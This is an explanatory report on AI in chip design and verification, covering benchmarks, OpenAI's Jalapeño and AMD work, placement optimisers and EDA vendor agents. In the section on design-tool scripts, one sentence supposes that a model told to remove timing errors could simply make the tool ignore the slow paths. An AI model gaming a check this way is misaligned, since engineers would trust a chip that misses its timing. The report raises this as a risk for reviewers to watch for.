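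In real projects, engineers don't get a ready-made list of properties to check. In *AssertLLM2*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave six general models full specifications for 83 real designs and asked for assertions that would catch bugs. The team then tested the assertions that held on the correct design against 20 faulty versions of it.

GPT-5.2 wrote valid syntax 95% of the time, and a proof tool confirmed about 22 of its 30 assertions per design. But those assertions caught only 10.2% of the faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in a typical run, catching 11.7%, and three runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro combined caught 18.5%. Many assertions were true but too weak to be useful. For example, an assertion that at most one of several signals is on doesn't check whether the right one is on. These models wrote their assertions without feedback from a proof tool and are no longer current, so newer agents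 would probably do better.

### Predicting the right output

A reference model is a program, usually written in an ordinary programming language, that calculates what the circuit should do. For the saturating adder, the single line of Python `min(a + b, 255)` is enough. A processor needs a much longer program, which has to store everything that affects later outputs.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues included this task in ChipBench, with 44 circuits to model in each of three languages, or 132 problems in all. They published scores for Python, which models usually write well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with only 15.9%. That figure gives equal weight to three groups with very different numbers of circuits, and counting each circuit equally would raise it to about 27%. The models wrote correct Python for around 40% of the stand-alone circuits. No model succeeded on the first attempt with any circuit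 that uses smaller modules, and none got more than one of the nine processor parts right.

GPT-6 Astra's 70.5% on DVBench suggests that general models have improved a lot since then, though part of the difference in scores comes from the test setup. DVBench agents can run the correct design and revise their predictions, while ChipBench's models had only a description.

### Finding the cause of a failure

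Models have been better at debugging than at other verification tasks for some time. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 53% of CVDP's faulty circuits, nine times its success rate at writing checkers. Debugging is probably easier because the faulty code is already in the prompt and most of it is right.

Models fix some types of bug more often than others. In ChipBench, Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 58% of the arithmetic errors, 53% of the wrong constants and 45% of the timing errors on its first attempt. It fixed two of the six state-machine errors, but six is too few to draw much of a conclusion from. Wrong constants used to be harder to fix. Jha and colleagues describe an earlier system that could repair four of the five types of bug its developers tried, all except wrong constants. A wrong constant often looks reasonable until someone compares it with the specification.

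The form of the evidence matters too. The complete signal recordings in ChipBench didn't help most models, while the targeted queries in SeqFeed did.

### When the circuit and the test share a mistake

A test can only catch a misunderstanding if it doesn't contain the same one. Suppose a specification says that an alarm must be on when the temperature exceeds 80 degrees, and a model reads this as "80 or more". It writes the circuit and then an assertion to check it:

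```systemverilog
assign alarm = (temp >= 8'd80);

assert property (@(posedge clk) alarm == (temp >= 8'd80));
```

At exactly 80 degrees, the alarm should be off, but the circuit turns it on and the assertion still passes. Even simulating every temperature won't reveal the error, because the assertion passes at all of them.

In DVBench, 26 of the 90 GPT-6 Astra testbenches that accepted the correct design had a reference model that was wrong on other inputs. The agent had written the reference model and chosen the test inputs, and none of those inputs exposed the errors.

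One remedy is to have a second model write the tests, since different models make different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 failed ten of the VerilogEval problems described earlier on all ten attempts, but other models solved four of them. However, two models can easily misread a vague sentence in the same way. Asking one model several times is a weaker remedy. *SpecAlign* (2026) has a model judge repeatedly whether an assertion contradicts the specification and takes a majority vote. This should remove occasional slips, but the vote will still be wrong if the model consistently misreads a word such as "exceeds".

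Hiding the circuit's code (RTL) from whoever writes the tests also helps. *ChatSVA* (2026) leaves RTL out of its input to avoid what it calls "co-source errors". But a model that can't see the code may not know the names of internal signals or the exact clock tick on which something happens. Wu and colleagues found that showing Claude Sonnet 4.5 the faulty code helped a lot on some designs, such as a small encryption circuit, where the model could spot the conflict with the specification. On larger designs, including a processor, the code misled the model and it caught fewer bugs.

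Formal proof doesn't solve the problem by itself. A proof engine would correctly confirm that the alarm circuit satisfies its assertion at every temperature. Proof is much more useful when the property comes from an independent source. If someone else had written `alarm == (temp > 8'd80)`, the engine would have found a counterexample at 80 degrees.

A trusted reference design is a good independent source of expected outputs for tests. Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues used CVDP's reference designs to write extra tests for 34 wrong designs. For 25 of them, all of which had passed the original tests, they confirmed a test that the wrong design failed and the reference passed. These tests were 3 to 39 clock cycles long. The researchers got the expected outputs by simulating the reference rather than from a model's reading of the specification. A company designing a new circuit usually has no such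 reference.

Human review is probably the best remedy for a misread specification. An engineer can compare a one-line assertion with a sentence of the specification much faster than they can check a whole circuit, though they could easily approve a mistake like the assertion in which ChipNeMo swapped two signals. It may be easier to review the plain-language list of features before the model writes any code. Qian and colleagues scored these lists for accuracy and completeness, and GPT-6 Astra's averaged 94 out of 100 when it ran in Codex. Its test plans, which describe how to check each feature, averaged 77. A reviewer would therefore have few features to correct but should look closely at the test plans.

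### Writing scripts for design tools

A typical Tcl script for layout in OpenROAD includes these lines, along with others that load the gate library and set up the floorplan:

```tcl
read_verilog netlist.v
link_design filter
create_clock -period 2.0 [get_ports clk]
global_placement -density 0.6
detailed_placement
report_worst_slack -max
```

The first two lines load the netlist and select the circuit called `filter`. The third sets the clock target to 500 million ticks a second. `global_placement` finds rough positions for the gates, and the density of 0.6 makes the tool leave some space between them. `detailed_placement` then moves each gate to a legal position. The last line reports how much time the slowest path has to spare. A result of −0.3 means a signal arrives 0.3 nanoseconds too late, and the engineer has to change something and run the tool again.

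A synthesis script works in much the same way but starts from the RTL, and its main command chooses the gates.

The ChatEDA system uses a language model to write such scripts. According to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, it divides a request into steps, writes a script for each and runs conventional tools from RTL to physical layout. An engineer could ask for a layout of `filter` that runs at 500 megahertz without remembering any of the commands above. The survey concludes that language models are becoming an interface to EDA algorithms, not replacing them.

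Current general models can operate design tools. In DVBench, GPT-6 Astra worked with a professional simulator and, when it ran in Codex, produced code that compiled for all 95 designs. But the organisers had already chosen the simulator's settings, so the task was easier than writing a layout script from scratch.

Scripts can also contain mistakes that no tool reports. If a model wrote `20.0` instead of `2.0` for the clock period, the script would run without errors and the timing report would look good, but the chip would be designed for a tenth of the intended speed. A model asked to remove all timing errors could do so by setting the tool to ignore the slow paths. Engineers should check a script's targets and exceptions especially carefully.

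### Do specialists keep an advantage with private information?

General models can learn OpenROAD's commands from public documentation. Commercial tools are harder to learn because vendors often give their manuals only to customers, and chip companies add their own scripts and rules. A model trained on this material has an advantage over one that wasn't.

In *Automated SVA Generation with LLMs*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this advantage for assertions. They collected about 80,000 examples from a company's private files, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 90% of them and tested it on the rest. On the most complex assertions, 62.1% of the specialist's syntactically valid answers had the right meaning, compared with 44.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, the best of three general models. The general models wrote valid syntax more often, but the specialist still did better if invalid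 answers are counted as wrong. It got about 46% of all its answers right, while Gemini got at most 44.6%.

The test favoured the specialist because the questions came from the same files as its training data. The team also didn't let the general models search those files for similar examples, though a company could easily set that up.

Other results suggest that such help would close at least part of the gap. In NVIDIA's ChipNeMo tests, a short explanation of the relevant functions let a larger general model overtake the specialist at hard Python scripts, though not at Tcl ones. *FVRuleLearner* (2026) gives general models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned rules for writing assertions, without retraining them. The rules improved the rate at which the models fixed faulty assertions by an average of 23%.

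Retrieval works only if the search finds the right passage, and some company methods appear in no manual, only as patterns across thousands of old scripts. Training may be a better way to teach a model those methods. Jha and colleagues report that search tools also tend to split documents in ways that suit ordinary prose, and they call for methods better suited to chip design. If a split separates a command from its list of options, the search may return the command without the information the model needs to use it.

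## What have general models changed in chips that get built?

General models have rewritten circuits in at least one working chip, OpenAI's Jalapeño, and in a design that AMD sent for manufacture in 2026. In both projects, engineers planned the chip and the models improved selected blocks of it. Agents have also designed whole processors from written specifications, but these are small and exist only as design files.

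These stages provide very different evidence. A simulated circuit may turn out too slow or too big once it has a layout. A tape-out means a company trusted the circuit enough to pay for masks. Only working silicon can confirm that the circuit runs at real speeds and voltages.

### The first cases

In 2023, GPT-4 wrote the Verilog for an 8-bit processor that went to tape-out (Blocklove, Garg and colleagues, *Chip-Chat*, 2023). An engineer planned the processor with GPT-4 in a long conversation, asked it for one piece at a time, ran the tools and pointed out mistakes. The design was tiny and used an old manufacturing process, but the model's code got through the ordinary design flow with an expert's guidance.

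Google's first case was a tiny change to an advanced chip. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tests each change and builds on the best ones. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for multiplying matrices. Google's engineers checked the change and accepted it for a future TPU, the company's own AI processor. However, the synthesis tools had found the same saving independently, so the chip would probably have been no bigger without AlphaEvolve's change.

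### Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits

Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, is built for inference, or running trained AI models. OpenAI did the core design and the chip company Broadcom contributed specific knowledge, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, its most detailed account of what its models changed.

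The work on Jalapeño's circuits began in early 2025, but press accounts disagree about which model OpenAI used. 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's post, names GPT-4o, while 雷峰网's *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, a more technical Chinese article, names o3-mini. The introduction to OpenAI's post refers only to "frontier models". Both candidates are general models, and both are weak by current standards. GPT-4o solved only about 60% of VerilogEval's short exercises at the first attempt.

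A weak model can still be useful here if design tools can easily reject its bad ideas, because one good version in a hundred is then enough. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations that would've taken humans* quotes Brockman, OpenAI's president, describing the method on the company's podcast. The team took components that people had already optimised and "just pour[ed] compute into it".

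The models changed circuits in two parts of the chip, the vector unit and the matrix unit. The vector unit applies the same operation to many numbers at once. The models changed its circuits for adding, multiplying and converting floating-point numbers, which are written in a binary form of scientific notation. The matrix unit multiplies grids of numbers, which is most of the work in running a language model. The models redesigned its floating-point circuits and its circuits for low-precision dot products.

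A dot product multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the results. 雷峰网 explains the circuit design choices with an example of 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers. A circuit could add the 16 products one after another, so a signal has to pass through 15 adders in a row. It could instead add the products in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. The second circuit still has 15 adders, but it is faster because a signal passes through only four of them.

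The designer must also decide where to put registers. A pipelined circuit splits its work into stages with registers between them, so that it can start a new calculation on every clock tick, before the last one finishes. The table shows how many bits one set of registers would have to store at each point in the example, if the numbers are unsigned.

| Registers placed after | Values to store | Bits in each | Total bits |
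|---|---|---|---|
| The multiplications | 16 | 16 | 256 |
| The first round of additions | 8 | 17 | 136 |
| The second round | 4 | 18 | 72 |
| The third round | 2 | 19 | 38 |
| The fourth round | 1 | 20 | 20 |

Moving the registers from the first position to the third saves 184 bits of storage. But the multiplication and two rounds of addition must then finish within a single clock tick, which may not be enough time.

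OpenAI's models tried different logic for the same calculation, moved work from one pipeline stage to another, made operations share hardware and reduced the data stored between stages. Synthesis tools mostly optimise the logic between registers and leave the registers roughly where the RTL puts them. A model that rewrites the RTL can therefore try designs that the synthesis tool would not reach.

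In one multiplier, the changes cut the area of the logic gates by about 15% and the delay from two clock ticks to one. An adder also shrank by about 15%, but its delay stayed at two ticks. The multiplier result is more surprising, because a faster circuit usually needs more gates. The original multiplier may have had time to spare in each tick, which would have let the model remove a set of registers without making the circuit miss its timing. 雷峰网 notes that OpenAI hasn't published the netlists from before and after the changes, so outsiders can't tell how the new multiplier works.

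Overall, OpenAI estimates that the models' changes reduced the area of the logic gates, or standard cells, by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit. In August 2026, OpenAI had given SemiAnalysis slightly different figures, which *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports as cuts of 8% in the area of the vector unit and 10% for the matrix unit. The vector figures may differ because the first covers only the standard cells and the second covers the whole unit. If standard cells filled about 60% of the vector unit and memory filled most of the rest, a 13% cut in the cells would make the whole unit about 8% smaller.

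These percentages apply to the two units, not the whole chip. If the units filled half of the chip, a 10% cut in both would free 5% of its area. That is still useful because OpenAI can use the space for more arithmetic circuits. OpenAI says in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that this is how it fitted more computing power into the chip without delaying it.

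### What the silicon tests confirmed

Samples of Jalapeño were already running AI models in the lab at the speed and power planned for production when OpenAI and Broadcom announced the chip in June 2026, according to OpenAI (2026). 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI also confirmed the general models' circuit improvements while testing the silicon.

Such tests can show that the rewritten multipliers and adders give correct answers at full speed. They can't directly measure the 13% saving in area, because OpenAI never manufactured a Jalapeño with the original circuits for comparison. The area figures are estimates from the design files, which is a normal way to measure area. The saving is probably real, but the manufactured chip adds little evidence about the amount saved.

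Jalapeño's overall performance is even weaker evidence of how much the models contributed. OpenAI measured Jalapeño doing 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems. Shan and his co-authors watched some of the tests in OpenAI's lab but did not run the full set themselves. They consider NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips a fairer comparison, because Rubin and Jalapeño both use HBM4, the latest type of fast memory. Jalapeño's memory and the way it moves data also affect its performance, and nobody has tested how much of the lead comes from circuits that AI changed.

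The tests used the first version of the chip, A0. By August, a second version was in the factory, with changes that Shan and colleagues expect to raise performance per watt by about 25%. They call these changes optimisations and don't say whether the changes also fix bugs. The first version could run large language models, but it may not be the one that OpenAI installs in quantity.

### AMD's processors

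OpenAI's work with AMD is a harder test in one way, because AMD's engineers had spent years improving the circuits before a model was used on them. 雷峰网 says that even a 1 or 2% gain is expensive on such mature designs. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 14% in power, performance and area (PPA) on important blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor. AMD also verified a single-digit percentage gain on important blocks of its next flagship CPU.

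The models rewrote the SystemVerilog for circuits that calculate, control other circuits or move data. After each change, they used Synopsys tools to check that the block still behaved correctly and to measure its power, performance and area. The results from these tools determined whether a rewrite was acceptable, as they did for the coding agents described earlier.

Checking this kind of change is harder than checking a new formula for addition. Suppose one block passes data to another with a handshake. The sender turns on a `valid` signal when it has data, the receiver turns on `ready` when it can accept data, and the data moves only when both are on. A model might save area by removing a register between the two blocks. The circuit would pass any test in which the receiver is always ready. But if the receiver paused while new data arrived, the circuit would have nowhere to store the old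 data and could lose it.

The usual equivalence check compares two designs register by register, so it doesn't work well when a model has moved or removed registers. A sequential equivalence checker instead starts both designs from reset and tries to prove that they behave the same for every legal sequence of inputs. "The same" needs a careful definition if the new circuit produces its result a clock cycle earlier, because the surrounding logic may still read the result at the old time. The proof can also become too large to finish. According to 雷峰网, OpenAI hasn't said which of these checks it used or how many versions the models tried.

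AMD has included some of the changes in a design that it recently sent for manufacture and put others into the production files for future versions. This is strong evidence that the changes work, because AMD would have to pay for a respin if one were wrong and so had good reason to check them thoroughly. But no measurements from finished AMD chips are public, and fabrication alone takes two to four months.

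It is also unclear what the 14% means. OpenAI hasn't published how much power, performance and area each changed, or how it combined them into one figure. The block might use 14% less power with the same speed and area, which would be a very large saving. Or OpenAI might have divided performance by power times area. A block that was 5% faster, used 4% less power and took up 4% less area would then count as 14% better:

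1.05 ÷ (0.96 × 0.96) ≈ 1.14

Both results would be useful, but they would mean different things for the finished product. It also matters at which design stage the result is measured. If a model merges two adders that never work at the same time, synthesis will report a saving. But the layout may then need longer wires to bring data to the shared adder, and extra gates to drive those wires, which can use up part of the saving.

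The 14% figure is the best result on selected blocks, so a customer shouldn't expect the finished processor to be 14% faster. Some coverage has overstated the result, including *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026), whose headline applies the figure to the whole graphics processor.

OpenAI also says that the project achieved about a year's normal progress in less than five months. This claim relies on an estimate of what engineers would have done without AI, since AMD didn't have a second team improve the same blocks that way. The estimate may be right, but it is weaker evidence than the tape-out.

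### Two small processors as a test

To measure how quickly the models are improving, OpenAI ran an experiment on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two open-source processor cores. Jalapeño and the AMD project don't show this, because OpenAI didn't repeat the work with each new model. Both cores use RISC-V, a public standard that defines the instructions a processor must understand. OpenAI ran the experiment entirely in software and didn't manufacture any of the results.

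Each model had two tasks. In one, it received a core's existing RTL and had to make the core run programs faster. In the other, it received only a written specification and a template for the core's inputs and outputs, and had to design the rest.

A design scored zero if it failed the functional tests or took up more than 16 times the area of the original core. Otherwise, the score combined the number of instructions the core completed per clock tick, on programs the model hadn't seen, with an estimate of its clock speed from Yosys, a free synthesis tool. Both numbers are necessary because it is easy to improve one while making the other worse. For example, a core that completes 0.25 instructions per tick at 400 MHz runs 100 million instructions a second, while a redesigned core that completes 0.8 per tick at 300 MHz would run 240 million.

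OpenAI scored 9,881 runs across five models and several token limits. With about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average on both cores when improving existing RTL. On PicoRV32, it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model from the same year. That is a fast improvement, but PicoRV32 has plenty of room for improvement because its designers wanted a small core rather than a fast one, and the models could make it up to 16 times bigger.

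All five models scored higher when they designed a core from scratch than when they had working code to start from, though the latter would seem easier. GPT-6.2 Astra's average was above 0.7 for PicoRV32 and about 0.75 for Ibex, on a normalised scale.

Part of the explanation is that a model starting from a specification can choose a faster arrangement of registers and control signals from the beginning. A model editing an existing core has to work with the arrangement already there, and a change in one place can break something elsewhere.

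But OpenAI acknowledges that the new cores might lack some of the original's extra instructions or its performance counters, which record events such as how many instructions the core has run. Leaving these out saves area and can remove slow paths that limit the clock speed. It also gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake, and any functional failure means a score of zero. A customer who needed the missing instructions couldn't use the faster core. The scores therefore don't show that replacing a core is better than improving it.

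The clock speeds are also optimistic, because Yosys estimates them before the core has a layout and can't fully account for wire delays. OpenAI plans to add stricter feature requirements, tighter area limits and timing checks after physical synthesis. For now, the experiment is good evidence that newer models are better at redesigning small processors, but weak evidence of how their designs would compare with a commercial core.

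### A processor from a 219-word specification

Verkor, a start-up, has taken an agent further through the design flow. The company reported in *Design Conductor* (2026) that its agent, which runs on general models, turned a 219-word requirements document into a complete layout for a RISC-V processor in 12 hours. The processor met its timing targets at 1.48 GHz.

This went beyond OpenAI's experiment because it included physical design. The agent wrote the RTL, tested it, ran the layout tools and revised the design when it was too slow. Being able to test and revise its work probably explains much of its advantage over the models that failed on most of ChipBench's processor parts.

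However, nobody can manufacture the layout as it stands. It uses ASAP7, a set of design files that universities developed for research and teaching. The files imitate a 7-nanometre process but don't describe any foundry's actual process. A company would have to repeat the physical design with a foundry's own files and pass that foundry's signoff checks.

People made the important choices before the agent started. Verkor's engineers wrote the requirements and built the system that guides the models through the design flow, and the layout tools were conventional. Choosing a RISC-V processor also helped. The instruction set is fully documented, there are many open-source cores to learn from, and public simulators give an agent a trusted reference for what each program should do. A simple RISC-V core is also a common student project, so the models had probably seen many examples in training.

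### How much of Jalapeño's speed came from AI?

OpenAI says Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip of its kind. AI probably helped, but the public evidence can't show how much. OpenAI also had an expert team, a lot of money and an experienced partner.

At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, OpenAI's engineers counted the nine months from the first RTL, according to ServeTheHome (2026). Shan and his co-authors count about 16 months, starting from the team's first hires in mid-2024. The nine-month figure therefore excludes roughly seven months of hiring and planning.

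The dates in the table come from OpenAI, Shan and colleagues, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), except the date for the first RTL, which is calculated as nine months before the tape-out.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the chip team |
| About February 2025 | Engineers start the RTL |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| June 2026 | OpenAI shows working samples |
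| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes test results, and a second version is in the factory |
| End of 2026 | OpenAI plans to install a limited number of systems |
| 2027 | Production increases, mostly towards the end of the year |

OpenAI describes the nine months as "from design to production" in one line of its June announcement. This is misleading because in August 2026, nine months after the tape-out, the company was still checking that the chip was ready for production.

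OpenAI gives AI only part of the credit for the chip's fast development. In its June announcement, it also credited close work between its hardware and software teams and Broadcom's expertise in turning a design into silicon, and said AI models were used in "parts of the design and optimization process". In August, it added that AI had helped the team explore different circuits and had shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying them. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* also attributes the schedule partly to AI and emphasises Broadcom's work on implementation and packaging.

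Broadcom's part matters because it includes much of the work after the RTL, where language models have so far helped least. Writing multipliers faster doesn't shorten placement, routing or signoff. OpenAI also had no older product to stay compatible with, so its engineers could leave out features that NVIDIA has to keep.

Shan and colleagues are more enthusiastic about AI, saying the schedule shows that claims of AI speeding up chip design are real. But they add that the result is no surprise, because OpenAI spent heavily, made pragmatic decisions and has an exceptional team. If those factors are enough to explain the schedule, it is not strong evidence that AI sped up the design.

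Money alone probably doesn't explain the success. Shan and his co-authors point out that Meta and Microsoft have worked on their own AI chips for much longer with less success, and neither is short of money. Microsoft also had access to OpenAI's models, so access to AI can't be the whole explanation either. The team and its decisions seem a better explanation, though two other companies are too few to settle it.

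In the most specific and most modest claim about time, Brockman said that the models found optimisations that would have taken human designers weeks. *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI halved the usual development time, which would mean saving about nine months if Roach was referring to the nine-month figure. A few weeks saved on arithmetic circuits would explain only a small part of that. The rest would have to come from AI's help with other work, such as verification, or from causes unrelated to AI.

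AI's contribution is easier to measure in the software that runs on Jalapeño, because OpenAI could compare it with human work. For selected parts of one language model, AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as human experts' versions. OpenAI's engineers also used Codex to get three models that weren't in the original plan running well on the chip within two months. This work came after the tape-out, so it made the chip useful sooner but can't explain the nine months.

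## Which design steps still depend on specialist tools?

Synthesis, simulation, proof, routing and signoff still depend on EDA engines, which language models mostly operate rather than replace. Some other steps, such as laying out logic cells, still depend on learned optimisers. General models have begun to compete with these optimisers at choosing tool settings and arranging large blocks, usually by guiding a conventional program or rewriting part of it.

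### How AlphaChip and PrefixRL work

AlphaChip decides where to put a circuit's macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described it in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021). It places the macros on a grid one at a time. At each step, a neural network reads the netlist and the positions chosen so far, and gives every free position a probability. After the last macro, a conventional method spreads the ordinary gates around them, and a program scores the result:

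reward = −(wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is, density measures how tightly the gates are packed, and λ and γ set how much each counts. Real routing would take too long to run after every attempt, so the program estimates the wirelength. For each connection, it draws the smallest rectangle around the points to be joined and adds its width and height. For points at (2, 1), (5, 3) and (4, 7), the rectangle is 3 wide and 6 high, so the estimate is 9.

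Training makes the network more likely to repeat choices that led to high rewards. Google first trains it on older circuits, so it can apply what it learned to a new one. In the 2021 paper, AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of Google's engineers in power, performance and area.

Other researchers dispute that AlphaChip beats good conventional software. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method for *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They found that a commercial placer and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and keeps mostly the helpful ones, often did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had skipped the training on older circuits, used much less computing power and stopped too early. Those are serious flaws in the comparison,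 but Google's training circuits are private, so outsiders can't repeat its version exactly. Google has used AlphaChip on several generations of its TPUs, which is good evidence that the system is useful there but weaker evidence that it beats a well-tuned conventional placer.

PrefixRL works on a smaller problem, the logic that carries digits in an adder. Each bit position generates a carry if both input bits are 1, and passes on an incoming carry if exactly one of them is 1. Call these two signals g and p. The signals for two neighbouring groups of bits combine like this:

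g = g_high OR (p_high AND g_low)

p = p_high AND p_low

An adder can combine the groups in many different orders and still give the right sum. A 64-bit adder that works from one end to the other needs only 63 cells to combine them, but a carry may have to pass through all 63. In one standard tree-shaped design, a carry passes through at most six cells, but the design uses 192. A huge number of designs fall between these two, and the best one depends on the speed the chip needs.

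PrefixRL starts with a working adder and adds or removes one cell at a time. A synthesis tool turns each version into gates, and the system receives a reward for reducing area and delay. This process produced the 64-bit adder mentioned earlier, which is 25% smaller than the standard tools' version. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, Bill Dally called PrefixRL's designs "bizarre" and said they were 20 to 30% better than human ones. NVIDIA reported in 2022 that training for the 64-bit adder took over 32,000 GPU-hours.

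The EDA vendors sell learned optimisers too. Synopsys's DSO.ai searches over the settings of its synthesis and layout tools, such as how tightly to pack the gates and how much effort to spend on timing. Cadence's Cerebrus does the same for Cadence's tools and can also vary the floorplan.

### Have general models matched them?

General models have had some good results in physical design, but researchers have rarely tested them directly against the systems above. It also matters whether the model chose positions itself, picked settings for a layout tool, or wrote part of the program that makes the layout.

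VeoPlace, which Uchendu and colleagues described in *See it to Place it* (2026), comes closest to having a general model make a layout. A general model that can read images looks at earlier layouts and suggests a region of the chip for each macro. A separate placer then chooses the exact positions within those regions, and the system builds on the layouts with the shortest wires. VeoPlace beat the best earlier learning-based method on nine of ten public circuits, with no special training of the general model.

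That result is impressive for a model with no training in placement, and it weakens the argument that language models can't help with geometry, at least for models that can see the layout. But the placer still did the precise work, and the layout was scored on wirelength. A layout with slightly shorter total wirelength can still miss its timing targets if the few wires most critical to timing got longer.

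Choosing settings suits a language model better, because the settings and the reports are text. In *ORFS-agent* (2025), Ghose, Kahng and colleagues had general models tune the open-source OpenROAD tools. After each batch of runs, the model read the results and chose the next settings. The agent improved wirelength and clock period by over 13%, and used 40% fewer runs than Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing settings.

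This makes general models credible competitors to DSO.ai and Cerebrus, which do similar work. It doesn't show that general models are better, because Bayesian optimisation is not the method those products use and OpenROAD is not a commercial layout tool. A public comparison may take a while, since tool licences often restrict publishing benchmarks.

Yao and colleagues used language models to write code instead, in *Evolution of Optimization Algorithms for Global Placement via Large Language Models* (2025). Their system asked a model for new versions of the mathematical routines inside a placer, tested them and had the model combine and improve the best ones. The new routines shortened the estimated wirelength by an average of 5 to 8% on three sets of public circuits. They were tailored to each circuit, so a user would have to repeat the search to get the same benefit on a new design.

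Once the search is over, the placer runs without a language model. The model has replaced some of the work of people who invent placement algorithms, and the result is a better conventional program. For EDA vendors, this may be a bigger change than a model that tunes settings, because a competitor could use the same method to improve an open-source tool. But a placer is only one part of a layout flow, and it is easy to test.

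There is less evidence on timing repair, where engineers resize gates, add buffers or move logic until every signal arrives on time. Verkor's agent revised its small processor until the layout met its timing targets, but this was only one design on a research process. In July 2026, Synopsys announced an agent workflow that tunes and finishes layouts by running Fusion Compiler, the company's main synthesis and layout tool. The announcement, Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Advances Agentic AI Chip Design with AMD and Microsoft*, reports that initial results improved but doesn't give a number.

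General models now work on the same kind of arithmetic-circuit problem as PrefixRL. OpenAI's models cut the area of one of Jalapeño's adders by about 15%. This result can't be compared with PrefixRL's 25%, because the adders were different and OpenAI's models started from a circuit that people had already optimised. Both systems used conventional tools to measure every attempt. A useful test would give a general model and PrefixRL the same adder, synthesis tool and computing budget.

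General language models seem less likely to replace NVCell for now. Cell layout has strict rules, a fast automatic checker and thousands of similar cells, so a small specialist system can be trained for it with little compute. In March 2026, Dally still presented NVCell as NVIDIA's method for cell layout.

### Why the engines remain

Many steps in chip design, such as timing analysis, need an exact answer rather than the likely one a language model produces. Suppose a clock ticks every 1 nanosecond. A signal leaves a register after 0.08 nanoseconds, spends 0.60 in four gates and 0.20 in wires, and must arrive 0.05 before the next tick. That adds up to 0.93, leaving 0.07 nanoseconds to spare. If heat and a low supply voltage make the gates and wires 15% slower, the total becomes 1.05 and the signal arrives too late.

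A timing engine repeats this arithmetic for every path under many combinations of conditions. If a language model guessed the answers and got 99.9% right, it would be wrong about roughly 1,000 paths on a chip with a million, and nobody would know which ones.

Simulation and equivalence checking still depend on specialist tools. If a language model simulates a circuit and makes an error on one clock tick, the error affects all the later ones. Proving that two circuits are equivalent is even stricter, because the proof has to cover every possible input, and a language model's output that they match doesn't guarantee that. Specialist tools also need far less computing power for this work, and they give the same answer each time, so an engineer can reproduce a failure.

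Manufacturing adds a commercial barrier because each foundry writes its design rules as files for particular checking tools and certifies the tools it trusts for each process. For example, Design & Reuse's *Siemens Automates Chip Design with AI Agents* lists a July 2026 certification of Siemens' design tools for two new Intel processes, 14A and 18A-P. A company that relied on an uncertified checker would risk an expensive respin.

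General models are very good at writing software, so someone could use them to build a cheaper simulator or rule checker to replace today's engines. The new program would need years of difficult test cases and the foundries' cooperation before chip companies trusted it for an expensive tape-out. A model might speed up the programming a great deal but speed up the testing and the work with foundries less.

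### What the vendors sell

All three large vendors now sell agents that run the vendors' own engines. Downing (2026) reports in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that these agents depend on the older tools and mostly use NVIDIA's software.

On 28 September 2026, Synopsys announced Autopilot, a platform that runs its AgentEngineer agents. The agents cover verification, layout, analogue circuits, manufacturing and physical simulation. An agent for a whole job, such as verification, can pass smaller tasks to other agents, such as one that raises test coverage. The platform gives the agents written procedures, a memory of earlier work and controlled access to the tools. Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, counts seven specialised agents and says Synopsys planned to make them generally available by the end of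 the year.

The specialist part of AgentEngineer is therefore largely the software around the model. Customers can choose models from Synopsys, its partners or other companies, according to Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*. Scientific Computing World reports that Synopsys developed some of the agents with NVIDIA's Nemotron models, the open family that also did well in the ACE-RTL loop.

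Synopsys advertises "up to 50x faster verification closure", which at best would cut 50 days of work to one. Verification closure is the work of reaching the test targets and clearing the remaining failures. For finding and fixing bugs, the company's July results from early evaluations showed a 25 to 40% cut in cycle time, which would reduce 50 days to 30 at best. The two figures describe different work, and the 50x figure is a best case, so a customer should probably plan for something closer to the July results.

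Cadence introduced its ChipStack AI Super Agent in February 2026. It writes RTL and testbenches, plans tests, runs Cadence's verification tools and debugs the failures. Customers can use it with Nemotron models on their own computers or with models in the cloud, including OpenAI's GPT.

Siemens' agents use models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the company's EDA engines recheck the results, according to Design & Reuse. Siemens says this setup cut the time for cell characterisation from weeks to days. In this step, engineers simulate each logic gate under many conditions to work out its speed and power. Here too, the simulator produces the numbers, and the agents save time by organising the runs and handling failures.

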